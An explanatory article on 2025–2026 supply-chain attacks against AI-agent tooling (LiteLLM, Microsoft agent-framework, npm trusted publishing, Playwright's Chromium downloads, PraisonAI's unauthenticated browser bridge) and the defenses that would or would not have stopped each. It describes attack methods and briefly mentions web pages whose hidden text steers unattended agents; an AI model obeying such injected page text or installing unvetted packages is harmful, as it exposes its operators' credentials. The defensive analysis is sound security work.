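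Users who want new versions can wait a few days before installing them. PyPI recommends a delay of, for example, three days, with an exception for security fixes. Three days would have been ample here.

### How many downloads

The available figures for March disagree, even about how long the packages were online.

| Source | Time online | Downloads of the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
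| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

FutureSearch counted downloads in PyPI's public logs, but only for the 46 minutes when it believed the packages were available. If PyPI is right that they were available for longer, FutureSearch missed the later downloads. The download rates are closer than the totals, at roughly 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, although most reports repeat "about 40 minutes".

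PyPI also estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a specific version and took the newest one. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions were downloaded 780 times a minute.

None of these figures measures the number of victims. A build system that ran ten times may have downloaded the package ten times, and a company can download a package once and distribute it to many machines. About 69% of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of 1.82.8, the version with the .pth file. The other 31% were harmful only where something loaded the proxy module.

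### The estimate of 434,000 pipelines

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK (2026) published much larger numbers. It said it had identified more than 2,500 organizations that "may have been potentially affected" by the March incident, and it put the number of software pipelines at 434,000. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Internal copies could explain some of the gap, but its size is a reason to check what CloudSEK counted.

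The figure of 434,000 seems to count files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the company Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files. Of these, 118,829 were dumps from machines that run build pipelines, and Hudson Rock tied the material to 2,488 business domains. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also describes the 434,000 as captured files. One pipeline may run many times and leave several files, so there could be far fewer separate pipelines.

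Most of the material also appears to predate the LiteLLM packages. SOCRadar found that 95% of the 2,500 affected organizations had been exposed before version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI, at the end of a five-day collection run that began with Trivy. If that is right, only about 125 were first exposed through LiteLLM or later. LiteLLM may have had more victims than that, because some of the other organizations may also have installed it.

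Corgea therefore treats the August figures as a reconstruction of what the whole campaign could have exposed, and warns against reading them as a count of LiteLLM installations or of credentials that attackers used. The figures reflect the reach of the altered security scanner more than that of LiteLLM. The stolen data is still real, and an organization named in it has good reason to investigate.

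### October 2026: a signed release from the wrong source

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it began signing its container images and publishing through a verified workflow instead of with a permanent token. Only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release. Then on 21 October, according to LiteLLM (2026), "our own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious" version 1.107.0.

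The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the company's analysis of the cause. In May, a configuration file with a master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental systems ended up in a public repository. The team noticed but never revoked the key. In October, attackers used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organization's owner, then ran workflows that stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attackers used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.

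In October, the attackers ran malicious workflows on LiteLLM's own pipeline. Build records cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) show that the altered release process took its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. According to IT-Administrator, the official source of 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so an audit of it would again have found nothing. The malicious code again ran whenever Python started.

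A careful user had fewer warning signs this time. In March, FutureSearch argued that publishing through a verified workflow would have prevented the attack, because the attacker would have had to compromise the workflow. In October, the attackers compromised it. A signature shows that a file went through LiteLLM's release process, and the harmful file had gone through it. The build records named the wrong repository, but someone had to check them and notice that the name had one extra hyphen.

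The October release also reached people whom the March packages had missed, because official container images with tags such as "latest" included it for about two and a half hours. The security company Wiz, cited by The Vanguard USA, put the downloads from PyPI at about 49,000. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe both times.

### Lookalike packages

Attackers can also publish a harmful package without compromising a real project. PyPI says most of the harmful packages it handles are new, and many have names similar to those of popular packages. Publishing a new package is much easier than stealing a token, because anyone can register an unused name.

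One such package targeted people looking for Browser Use. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), published on 13 July, describes browser-use-headless 0.1.4, a copy of a legitimate package with a password stealer added. A "headless" browser runs without a visible window, so the name suggests a version of Browser Use for servers. Users would have had little reason to be suspicious, because Browser Use publishes companion packages with similar names, such as browser-use-core.

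The stealer was in an ordinary Python file, about 90 blank lines below the legitimate code. Someone scrolling through the file could easily have mistaken the gap for the end of the file. When a user ran the program, it imported this file, and the hidden code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets and sent them to an unrelated server. According to one of the two analyses in OSV's entry, the attacker quickly tested whether the stolen credentials worked.

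Reading the code of browser-use-headless would have exposed this attack, but an audit of Browser Use does not cover that package. Browser Use's maintainers also cannot prevent such a package by protecting their accounts. Pinning does not help either, since the recorded hash would be that of the harmful file. The useful check is for the user to compare the package name with the one in the real project's instructions before first installing it.

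## Microsoft Agent Framework and npm: checking who published a package and from what source

Comparing the package name with the project's instructions exposes a lookalike such as browser-use-headless, but it did not help people who installed Microsoft's agent-framework on the evening of 17 November 2026. That package is the PyPI release of Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, and two new versions contained a program that stole passwords and access keys. Both versions came from Microsoft's PyPI publisher, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

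A month earlier, Bloom Security had described a flaw in npm that let strangers publish new versions of other people's packages without stealing a password. Users can check who published a package and from what source in several ways, but attackers got past most of them in 2026.

### Two harmful releases in 33 minutes

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the attacker published version 1.26.1 at about 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 about 33 minutes later, and that both were gone by roughly 21:20. PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1 before 1.26.2 appeared, but this had not removed the attacker's permission to publish.

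The agent-framework package mainly installs another package, agent-framework-core, which the attacker did not change. The toolkit therefore worked as usual while the stealer ran in the background, started by a .pth file like the one in LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* adds that in version 1.26.2 the attacker restored a Microsoft file that had been altered in 1.26.1 and moved the startup command into a new 23-byte file.

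The stealer copied stored passwords and requested new credentials from cloud services. Version 1.26.2 tried to obtain the identity tokens that GitHub gives to automated build jobs, which some projects use to publish their packages. StepSecurity, one of three companies that caught the releases, said nobody had confirmed that any service issued a token, but warned that changing stored passwords does not cancel identity tokens already issued. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments completely because going back to a clean version was not enough.

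Nobody has published a count of the affected machines. The package normally gets about 190,000 downloads a month, or about 200 every 45 minutes at an even rate. That is only a rough guide, because some of those downloads would have been of older versions.

### What caused it

Help Net Security notes that none of the security companies' reports explain how the attacker got permission to publish. Two newspapers that summarize the same article in The Register give different accounts. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* attributes it to unauthorized access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organization. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) says only that researchers suspect someone got into an account that could publish the package. Microsoft told The Register that it had made some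 repositories private while it looked for malicious content. At the end of November it still could not say when it would reopen the agent-framework repository.

The cause of the attack determines which defense would have worked. If the attacker stole a PyPI password, Microsoft could have prevented the attack by not having one, but an attacker who controlled Microsoft's GitHub organization could have used its normal release process.

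An earlier attack on Microsoft's durabletask, a library for long-running tasks, is better understood. On 19 May 2026, someone used a stolen PyPI token to upload three malicious versions. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no matching commits or tags in the GitHub repository and no publishing workflow run that day. The attacker had built the packages elsewhere and uploaded them directly. StepSecurity reports that Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew the versions. The attacker could bypass Microsoft's build pipeline because PyPI also accepted uploads made with the token.

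### Pinned hashes and signatures

IT-Administrator's claim that lock files would not have protected users of agent-framework is true only of a lock file made or updated during those 45 minutes. A lock file from the day before would have kept 1.26.0, the last clean version, and an installer that checks hashes would have refused any other file.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the user recorded earlier. Someone who updated their lock file at 21:10 would have recorded the stealer's hash, and their installer would have kept accepting that file from any internal copy after PyPI removed it.

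A publisher signs a file with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with access to the private key signed it. LiteLLM signs its container images this way and offers two commands for checking them. The one it recommends takes the public key from a fixed commit, a saved state of the source code that nobody can alter. The other takes the key from a release tag, which is easier to read but relies on rules that stop people from moving tags. An attacker who could replace both the image and the public key could sign the image with their own key, and the check would still succeed.

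Getting the right public key does not help if the attacker controls the signing system. LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 had a genuine signature because the attacker controlled the system that signed it.

### Trusted publishing

The tokens stolen from LiteLLM in March and from durabletask in May were permanent passwords that worked from any computer. Trusted publishing replaces them with credentials that last a few minutes and belong to one build job. It works like this:

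1. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. Datadog Security Labs describes this setting as a policy on who may publish what, and from where.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives the job a signed identity token that states the names of the repository and the workflow.
3. The job sends this token to the registry, which compares it with the maintainer's setting.
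4. If they match, the registry issues a short-lived credential, and the job uploads the package with it.

GitHub lists npm, PyPI and the main registries for .NET, Ruby and Rust among those that support trusted publishing. Others do not yet support it. On 30 November, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed it for Apple's Swift language, whose package manager supports only long-lived credentials.

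Trusted publishing proves that an upload came from the registered workflow, but not who started that workflow or whether they should have. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a password-stealing worm inside. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm checked the name of the workflow file but accepted it from any branch (a parallel version of the source). The attacker put a fake release workflow on temporary branches and never touched the protected main branch. According to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, maintainers can close this gap in about five minutes per package, but many leave the relevant field blank.

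Trusted publishing protects a package only if there is no other way to publish it. npm revoked its old permanent tokens in December 2025, but The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) pointed out that maintainers could still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step, such as a one-time code. npm aims to stop direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027.

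For maintainers who cannot switch to trusted publishing yet, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that can only submit a version for review. A maintainer must then approve the release with a second login step, which they can do only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A thief with such a token can't publish a new version without this approval, but can still move labels such as "latest" and so might be able to steer users to an old version with a known flaw.

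Human approval doesn't protect a package if an attacker controls the approver's account. The Hacker News describes an attack in which a fake email tricked a maintainer into giving up both a password and a one-time code. According to GitHub, npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner some time to notice a takeover.

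### The npm flaw: trusting a name that anyone could claim

Bloom found the weakness in step 3 of trusted publishing, where the registry compares the token with the maintainer's setting. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains it with statements from Bloom and GitHub, which owns npm.

GitHub identifies every repository by a name, made up of the owner and the project, and by a permanent number. The name can change, but the number cannot. GitHub puts both in the identity token, and npm compared only the name. An invented example shows how someone could exploit this:

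1. Anna registers the repository `anna-dev/webtools` as the trusted publisher of her npm package.
2. She later renames her GitHub account to `anna-labs`. Her repository moves with her, but npm still has the old name.
3. A stranger registers the free account name `anna-dev` and creates a repository called `webtools`, with a workflow file of the expected name.
4. The stranger runs the workflow. GitHub truthfully confirms that the job belongs to `anna-dev/webtools`, and npm lets it publish Anna's package.

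Nobody has stolen a password, and Anna's real source code is unchanged. The package would also carry a valid provenance attestation for the stranger's repository. Bloom sensibly advises users to check that the attestation names the right repository, but this is harder than it sounds because the stranger's repository has the name Anna's project used to have. A user who relied on old instructions would think it was correct.

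Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 npm packages vulnerable to it. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. GitHub does not let others reuse the names of heavily copied repositories after their owners rename or delete an account, and Bloom says its count excludes those repositories. It is unknown whether anyone used the flaw before Bloom reported it.

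Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six further messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that new trusted publishing settings expire unless the maintainer successfully publishes with them within 48 hours. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) also describes this change. The first successful upload ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also applies to settings that maintainers had used before the change. Maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository can make sure it does by deleting the setting and creating it again. Bloom says npm's connection to GitHub's competitor GitLab has the same weakness.

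AI agents install packages too, often without anyone reviewing them. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. The contributed article *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents encounter exposed packages, but not that this agent was in danger, because an exposed package was not necessarily harmful.

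### Provenance attestations and SLSA levels

Before relying on a provenance attestation, the user, or a program acting for the user, should check three things:

1. The signature on the attestation is valid.
2. The hash in the attestation matches the downloaded file.
3. The repository, the branch and the workflow are the ones the project really uses for its releases.

A program can do the first two checks on its own, but for the third, someone has to tell it what to expect. Attackers benefited when nobody had done so. The attestations of the Red Hat packages correctly named the temporary branches they were released from, so a rule that accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages.

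SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scheme for grading how far users can rely on such provenance records. At level 1 of its build scale, a record exists but may be easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

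An attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, shows why builds should not influence one another. According to SLSA (2026), one TanStack workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. An attacker used it to put harmful code into a cache of downloaded packages that several workflows shared. When the release workflow later loaded this cache, the attacker's code read the identity token from the build machine's memory and published directly to npm.

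No build level covers the quality of the source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes CloudSEK as saying, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." On 9 September 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a harmful version of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI programs to tools. The attacker could change the main branch, so the official workflow built the package and the attestation correctly named the attacker's commit.

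There is little good data on how many npm packages carry attestations. Since July 2025, npm has added them automatically to packages that use trusted publishing, though publishers can opt out (GitHub, 2025). Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* examined 27 of the most-downloaded npm packages in 2026 and found that about half didn't use it. Commit, which sells package scores, treats trusted publishing and provenance as nearly the same thing, so its count may mix the two. A sample of 27 popular packages also gives little idea of the rest of the registry.

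### Comparing a package with its source

A more direct check is to compare the published package with the source code it is supposed to come from. LiteLLM did this for its older releases after the March attack. It says it covered every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, but its published table lists 20 PyPI packages going back only to 1.81.3, and 20 container images going back to 1.78.0.

LiteLLM downloaded and hashed each file, searched it for known signs of the attack, and compared its contents with the matching commit. The row for version 1.82.6, for example, lists a hash beginning with 164a3ef3 and the commit 38d477507dad, and marks the package as clean and matching the source. Anyone who still has that file can compute its hash to check whether it is the one LiteLLM examined. They can also repeat the comparison, because the package and the source are both public.

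Suppose a careful user had put version 1.82.8 through the same steps on the morning of 24 March, before anyone had reported the attack.

| Step | Result for 1.82.8 |
|---|---|
| Compute the hash | A new number, with no trusted record to compare it with |
| Search for known signs of the attack | Nothing, since nobody had described the attack yet |
| Find the matching commit | None, because LiteLLM's repository had no tag or release for 1.82.8 |
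| Compare with the commit for 1.82.6 instead | An extra file, `litellm_init.pth`, and added code in `proxy_server.py` |

The missing release would have been reason enough not to install the package. The extra file would have been stronger evidence, because it was not in the source and would run every time Python started.

Version 1.82.7 would have been harder to judge because it had no extra file, only added code in `proxy_server.py`, which LiteLLM's developers also change for ordinary reasons. Without a matching commit, the user would have had to read the new lines and decide whether they belonged there.

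The choice of repository also matters when comparing a package with its source. Comparing the malicious LiteLLM release of October with the official repository should have revealed the harmful code, but comparing it with the lookalike repository named in the build records would probably have shown no difference, because the release process had taken its source from there.

A stricter method is to rebuild the package from the commit and compare the hashes. If they match, nobody added anything between the source and the package, provided the tools used for both builds were clean. But untampered builds often produce different hashes, because the files may contain the build time or depend on the exact version of a tool. Projects have to remove these differences first, which is called making the build reproducible. Both methods also require access to the source. While Microsoft kept the agent-framework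 repository closed, users without their own copy had no source to compare the packages with.

### Component lists and waiting periods

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions, but doesn't show whether they are safe. It is mainly useful after an incident, when a company with thousands of machines needs to know which of them had agent-framework 1.26.1. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* gives a command that checks one environment, but running it everywhere takes time, and it can't examine a build machine that no longer exists. A company therefore needs a new SBOM for every build, because one from 16 November would have shown version 1.26.0 even if a build the next evening had installed the credential-stealing 1.26.1.

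Waiting a few days before accepting a new release is simple and would have worked in all the recent cases. The two agent-framework releases were available for about 45 minutes in total. The harmful dforge-mcp release was the latest version for 36 minutes. LiteLLM says its March packages were online for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says about two and a half hours. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a GitHub service that can apply such a delay to a whole company, including its coding agents. The company can choose the length of the delay.

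If everyone waited before installing new releases, fewer early victims would raise the alarm. Security companies reduce this problem by examining releases as they appear, and three of them caught the agent-framework stealer. But they don't catch everything immediately. The LiteLLM attack in March was discovered partly because of a bug in the attackers' code, and a quieter attack could go undetected for longer than a three-day waiting period.

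### Which methods work against which attacks

The entries below assume that someone actually carries out each check before installing the package.

| Method | Stolen publishing password | Compromised build system | Malicious maintainer | Lookalike name | Honest bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and hash | Keeps out later releases | Keeps out later releases | Keeps out later releases | No help | Keeps the bug in place |
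| Signature | Helps if the thief lacks the signing key | No help if that system signs | No help | Helps if the user knows which key to expect | No help |
| Trusted publishing | Removes the password, if no other tokens remain | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Provenance attestation | Missing for a direct upload | May reveal a wrong repository or branch | No help | Reveals an unexpected repository | No help |
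| Comparison with source | Reveals added code | Reveals code added during the build | Reveals only code kept out of the repository | Helps if the user compares with the real project | No help |
| Component list | Finds affected machines later | Finds affected machines later | Finds affected machines later | Finds affected machines later | Finds machines that need the fix |
| Waiting | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if the name is new | Delays the fix |

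The column for malicious maintainers also applies to attackers who take over a maintainer's account, as in the dforge-mcp case. These attackers are hard to stop because their actions look authorized. In Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer describes how attackers attempt such a takeover. They posed as a professional contact and pressed the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link, and they approached the maintainers of many other widely used packages in the same campaign.

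Since no method stops every attack, it also helps to limit what a harmful package can do. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that builds should run in environments that the operator deletes after each job, with credentials that expire within the hour and outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

### Do pinning and waiting delay security fixes?

Waiting periods and pinned versions also delay security fixes, which is dangerous for some packages. Browser Use fixed a group of flaws in version 0.12.7 on 19 May 2026. A team with a three-day waiting period would have installed it on 22 May at the earliest, and a team that had pinned an older version and forgotten about it would still have the flaws today. Teams that haven't updated are at greater risk once a fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaws.

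The usual reply is to wait before installing ordinary releases but install security fixes at once. This makes sense because a harmful release can steal passwords within minutes from every machine that installs it, whereas a flaw harms a user only when an attacker finds a way to reach it. Teams can therefore judge how urgent a fix is by whether an attacker could reach the flaw in their software. GitHub, for example, can analyze whether a program calls the faulty function in a package. Likewise, the 2025 flaw in Browser Use's domain check was urgent only for teams that had set a list of allowed sites.

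Forgotten pins need regular scheduled reviews, in which the team can read what changed, run its tests and record the new hashes.

The exception for security fixes has two weaknesses. Some fixes, like Browser Use 0.12.7, come out before the flaw has a public CVE identifier, so a team may mistake them for ordinary releases and wait. An attacker can also label a harmful release as an urgent security fix. Teams should look for confirmation outside the project before they skip the waiting period, because an attacker who can publish the package may also be able to write its release notes.

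## Playwright and Chromium: the browser that an automation library downloads

A team that pins Playwright to a version also pins its browser, because each release downloads a specific build of Chromium. The team can use hashes and attestations to check where the library came from, but these don't cover the browser, which is downloaded separately. The browser also opens untrusted web pages, so attackers can reach an unfixed flaw in it more easily than one in most packages.

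### How a library drives and fetches a browser

An automation library does not display web pages itself. It starts a browser as a separate program and exchanges messages with it over a control channel. Suppose an agent wants to press a button labeled "Book":

1. The agent calls the library's function for clicking and names the button.
2. The library turns the call into browser commands and sends them, in Chromium's case through the Chrome DevTools Protocol.
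3. The browser finds the button, clicks it and sends back the result.
4. The library passes the result to the agent, which chooses its next step.

Puppeteer, a similar JavaScript library, uses the same protocol, according to Socket's *@playwright/browser-chromium*. Selenium, an older library, usually sends its commands through an additional driver program.

The library's package normally doesn't contain the browser. PyPI's *Playwright for Python* lists eight files for version 1.64.1, each between 34.7 and 48.5 megabytes, far smaller than an installed Chromium. Each has a hash and a provenance attestation, and Microsoft uploaded them through trusted publishing. Checking all of this would vet the library thoroughly but wouldn't cover the browser.

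The small npm package @playwright/browser-chromium downloads Chromium when someone installs it. A lock file would record the hash of that package but not of the browser it downloads. Puppeteer's downloader, documented on Chromium's code server, can fetch the latest stable build, so the same command may download a different build next month.

Each Playwright version determines which browser build it downloads. A packager's list for Playwright 1.55.0, on a code server at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, identifies Chromium by revision 1187 and version 140.0.7339.16 but gives no hash for it. Pinning the Playwright version therefore means that the same build is requested each time, but the user relies on the server and the connection to deliver it unaltered.

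### An installer that accepted any certificate

In September 2025, Jonathan Leitschuh of the security company Socket reported that some of Playwright's installation scripts did not protect that connection. When a program downloads a file over an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed document that proves the server belongs to, say, Google. The download program curl normally checks the certificate, but its `-k` option turns the check off. Five Playwright scripts used `-k`, according to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-7MVR-C777-76HP* (2025). Each script downloaded a browser installer and immediately ran it with administrator rights.

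To exploit this, an attacker had to intercept traffic between the user and the download server, for example by controlling a café's Wi-Fi. The attacker could then impersonate the server and send a harmful installer, which the user's computer would run with full system privileges.

The five scripts were only for macOS, and they installed the branded browsers, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, which Playwright does not install by default. The advisory's title wrongly suggests that Playwright downloaded all browsers this way. An agent on a Linux server with the usual Chromium would not have run the scripts, so the people at risk were mainly developers with Macs and teams with Mac build machines.

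The flaw is now CVE-2025-59288. Microsoft's official entry, in MITRE's *Playwright Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), describes it in only one sentence and lists the affected versions as 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.55.1. Microsoft rates it 5.3 out of 10, while GitHub's rating in OSV's *GHSA-7mvr-c777-76hp* (2025) is 8.7. The ratings differ partly because Microsoft judged that an attacker could read data but not change it, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker install software. GitHub's description of the harm is more convincing, even if few people were exposed. Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely, according to the copy of its advisory in STAR Labs' *Github* (2025).

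Leitschuh reported the flaw on 10 September and again through Microsoft's reporting portal on 11 September. Microsoft closed the second report the same day as "Complete - N/A". The next entry in the advisory's timeline, for 18 September, mentions a LinkedIn post by Leitschuh. Version 1.55.1, with the fix, came out on 23 September, and the CVE entry followed on 14 October. The timeline doesn't show whether the public post changed Microsoft's mind.

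GitHub's advisory lists only the npm package, although other packages contain copies of Playwright's scripts. For example, PowerShell Gallery hosts *playwright/package/bin/reinstall_chrome_beta_win.ps1*, the Windows counterpart of an affected script. It leaves the certificate check on but runs the downloaded installer without checking its hash. A scanner that looks only for an npm package called "playwright" would miss a copy inside another package.

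### How long a browser fix takes to reach an agent

A more common problem is that Playwright delivers a genuine browser with a known flaw. A Chromium fix from Google has to pass through the automation library and then the agent project before it reaches an operator who has pinned the versions of both.

Attackers can study the fix in the meantime. Google may keep the bug reports restricted, but its release text of 17 September 2025, copied in Vulners' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, points to a public log of every change in the new build.

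That release fixed CVE-2025-10585, which attackers were already using, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-600)* (2025). The flaw was a type confusion in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, meaning that V8 treated a piece of data as the wrong type. An attacker could use a malicious web page to corrupt the browser's memory, according to GCVE.

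The release dates below come from SourceForge (2025) for Playwright's JavaScript edition and from Microsoft's *Playwright for Python* for the Python edition. Playwright's *Release notes* give the browser build in each main version. The project in the last row is invented.

| Date | Event | Days since Chrome's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Playwright for Python 1.55.0 comes out with Chromium 140.0.7339.16 | |
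| 17 September | Google fixes the flaw in Chrome 140.0.7339.185 | 0 |
| 23 September | Playwright 1.55.1 for JavaScript comes out with Chromium 140.0.7339.186 | 6 |
| 11 November | Playwright for Python 1.56.0 comes out with Chromium 141.0.7390.37 | 55 |
| 1 December | An agent project that reviews its pins once a month adopts 1.56.0 | 75 |

Although six days is quick, the new Playwright was already one update behind when it came out on 23 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-615)* (2025) shows that Google released build 140.0.7339.207, with further security fixes, the same day.

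Python users waited much longer because Microsoft never published version 1.55.1 for Python. Many agent libraries, including Browser Use, are written in Python. The missing release probably also delayed the certificate fix for Python users on Macs, who would have had no corrected package until four weeks after the flaw became public. Microsoft has since published at least one small update for Python, version 1.64.1, which reached PyPI about eight days after the JavaScript edition.

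Python users could have told Playwright to use the Chrome already on the machine instead of waiting for Microsoft. Chrome can update itself, while the build that Playwright downloads stays the same until someone replaces it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advised Chrome users to turn on automatic updates because of this flaw.

Updating Playwright promptly does not always remove browser flaws that Google has already fixed. Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)* (2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 Google fixed CVE-2026-11645, another V8 flaw that attackers were using, in Chrome 149.0.7827.102 and .103. Playwright 1.61.0 came out a week later with build 149.0.7827.55, which falls in the affected range given in TechRadar's *Update Chrome now*.

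Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists five bug fixes and no new browser for version 1.61.1, released on 23 June. Playwright moved to Chromium 151 with version 1.62.0 on 24 July, 46 days after Chrome's fix.

In September, Chrome 153 fixed the seventh Chrome flaw of 2026 known to be exploited by attackers, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). That is roughly one every five weeks. Playwright's main releases came 33 to 42 days apart between June and October, so a team that relies on those releases for browser updates could expect a newly exploited flaw about as often as a new browser.

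Old versions of Playwright also have flaws. Until version 1.65, for instance, Playwright could send websites the user's password for a proxy, a server that relays the browser's traffic. Microsoft announced the fix under "Breaking Changes", so someone watching only for security advisories would have missed it.

Newer versions can also add risks. Since version 1.64, Playwright's MCP server, which connects AI programs to the browser, has by default let the agent use tools defined by the web page it is visiting. An operator who updates to get the browser fix also gets this feature, and has to start the server with `--no-webmcp` to turn it off.

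### Why agents are more exposed than people

A person's Chrome usually updates itself, and the person may notice a strange page or close a tab. An agent may open hundreds of pages overnight with nobody watching, and it chooses many of them from search results or links that strangers wrote. An attacker can exploit a flaw like CVE-2025-10585 just by getting the agent to load a page. As in Amiet's attack on web-ui, the model does not have to follow any injected instructions, so training it to resist prompt injection does not remove this risk.

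Chromium runs the code of web pages in a sandbox, where processes have very few permissions, so an attacker who takes over one of them still can't read the user's files. CVE-2026-11645 lets an attacker run code inside this sandbox, but the attacker needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

Some operators start Chromium with `--no-sandbox`, often because they run it as root in a container, and Chromium refuses to start as root without that option. With the sandbox off, the V8 flaw alone gives the attacker all the rights of the account that runs the browser. If the agent runs under the same account, the attacker can also access its model keys and stored passwords. The container still protects the rest of the computer, but the agent's secrets are usually inside the container.

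It is unknown how often attackers use such flaws against agents. Google gave no details about the attacks in June 2026, and they may have targeted only a few people. The risk also depends on the task, since an agent that visits only a government booking site is much less exposed than one that researches arbitrary questions on the open web.

### PraisonAI's open control channel

An attacker who can reach the control channel doesn't need a flaw in the browser, because the browser carries out commands from the channel as part of its normal operation. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, had this problem until April 2026. It includes a bridge, a small server that passes commands to an extension in the user's browser. GitLab's *PraisonAI Browser Server allows unauthenticated WebSocket clients to hijack connected extension sessions* (2026) describes an attack that worked like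 this:

1. The user starts the bridge, which by default listens on 0.0.0.0. This means that it accepts connections through every network the computer is on, including the office Wi-Fi.
2. The attacker's program connects to the bridge, which asks for no password.
3. The program leaves out the Origin header, a line in which a browser states which website a request comes from. The bridge accepts the connection anyway.
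4. The program asks for a new session, and the bridge forwards the order to the extension.
5. The user's browser carries out the attacker's task, and the bridge sends the results to the attacker.

Checking the Origin header helps protect against malicious web pages, because the browser sets the header and the page cannot remove it. Programs other than browsers can omit it, so the check can't replace a password.

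GitLab rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 and lists 1.5.140 as the fixed version. To exploit it, an attacker had to reach the bridge while a browser was connected. A firewall would normally have blocked attackers from the internet, but perhaps not someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

Other computers could not have reached a bridge that listened only on localhost, and a secret token would also have blocked other programs on the same machine. Playwright has a similar feature, `browser.bind()`, which lets several programs share one browser. By default, it uses a named pipe rather than a network port. An operator can switch to a network connection by specifying a host and port, and the host should be localhost unless other machines need access.

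The package browse-mcp let its caller save downloads anywhere the program had permission to write. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Browse-Mcp package* (2026) lists two possible attackers: a malicious program connected to the tool, and a web page whose hidden text steers an unattended agent. A password on the channel does not stop the web page's attack, because the agent is a legitimate user of the channel, so the tool itself has to limit where it will write.

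### What a user can check

The browser's version is the easiest thing to find out, because Playwright reports it through `browser.version`. The user can compare it with the fixed version in Google's latest security notice. The comparison needs the full version number, since 149.0.7827.55 and 149.0.7827.103 are both "Chrome 149" but only the higher build has the June fix. A higher major version is good evidence that the browser has the fix, but not proof, because Google works on several versions at once and has to add the fix to each. The check should run every time the agent starts, since a browser that was current last week may now be out of date.

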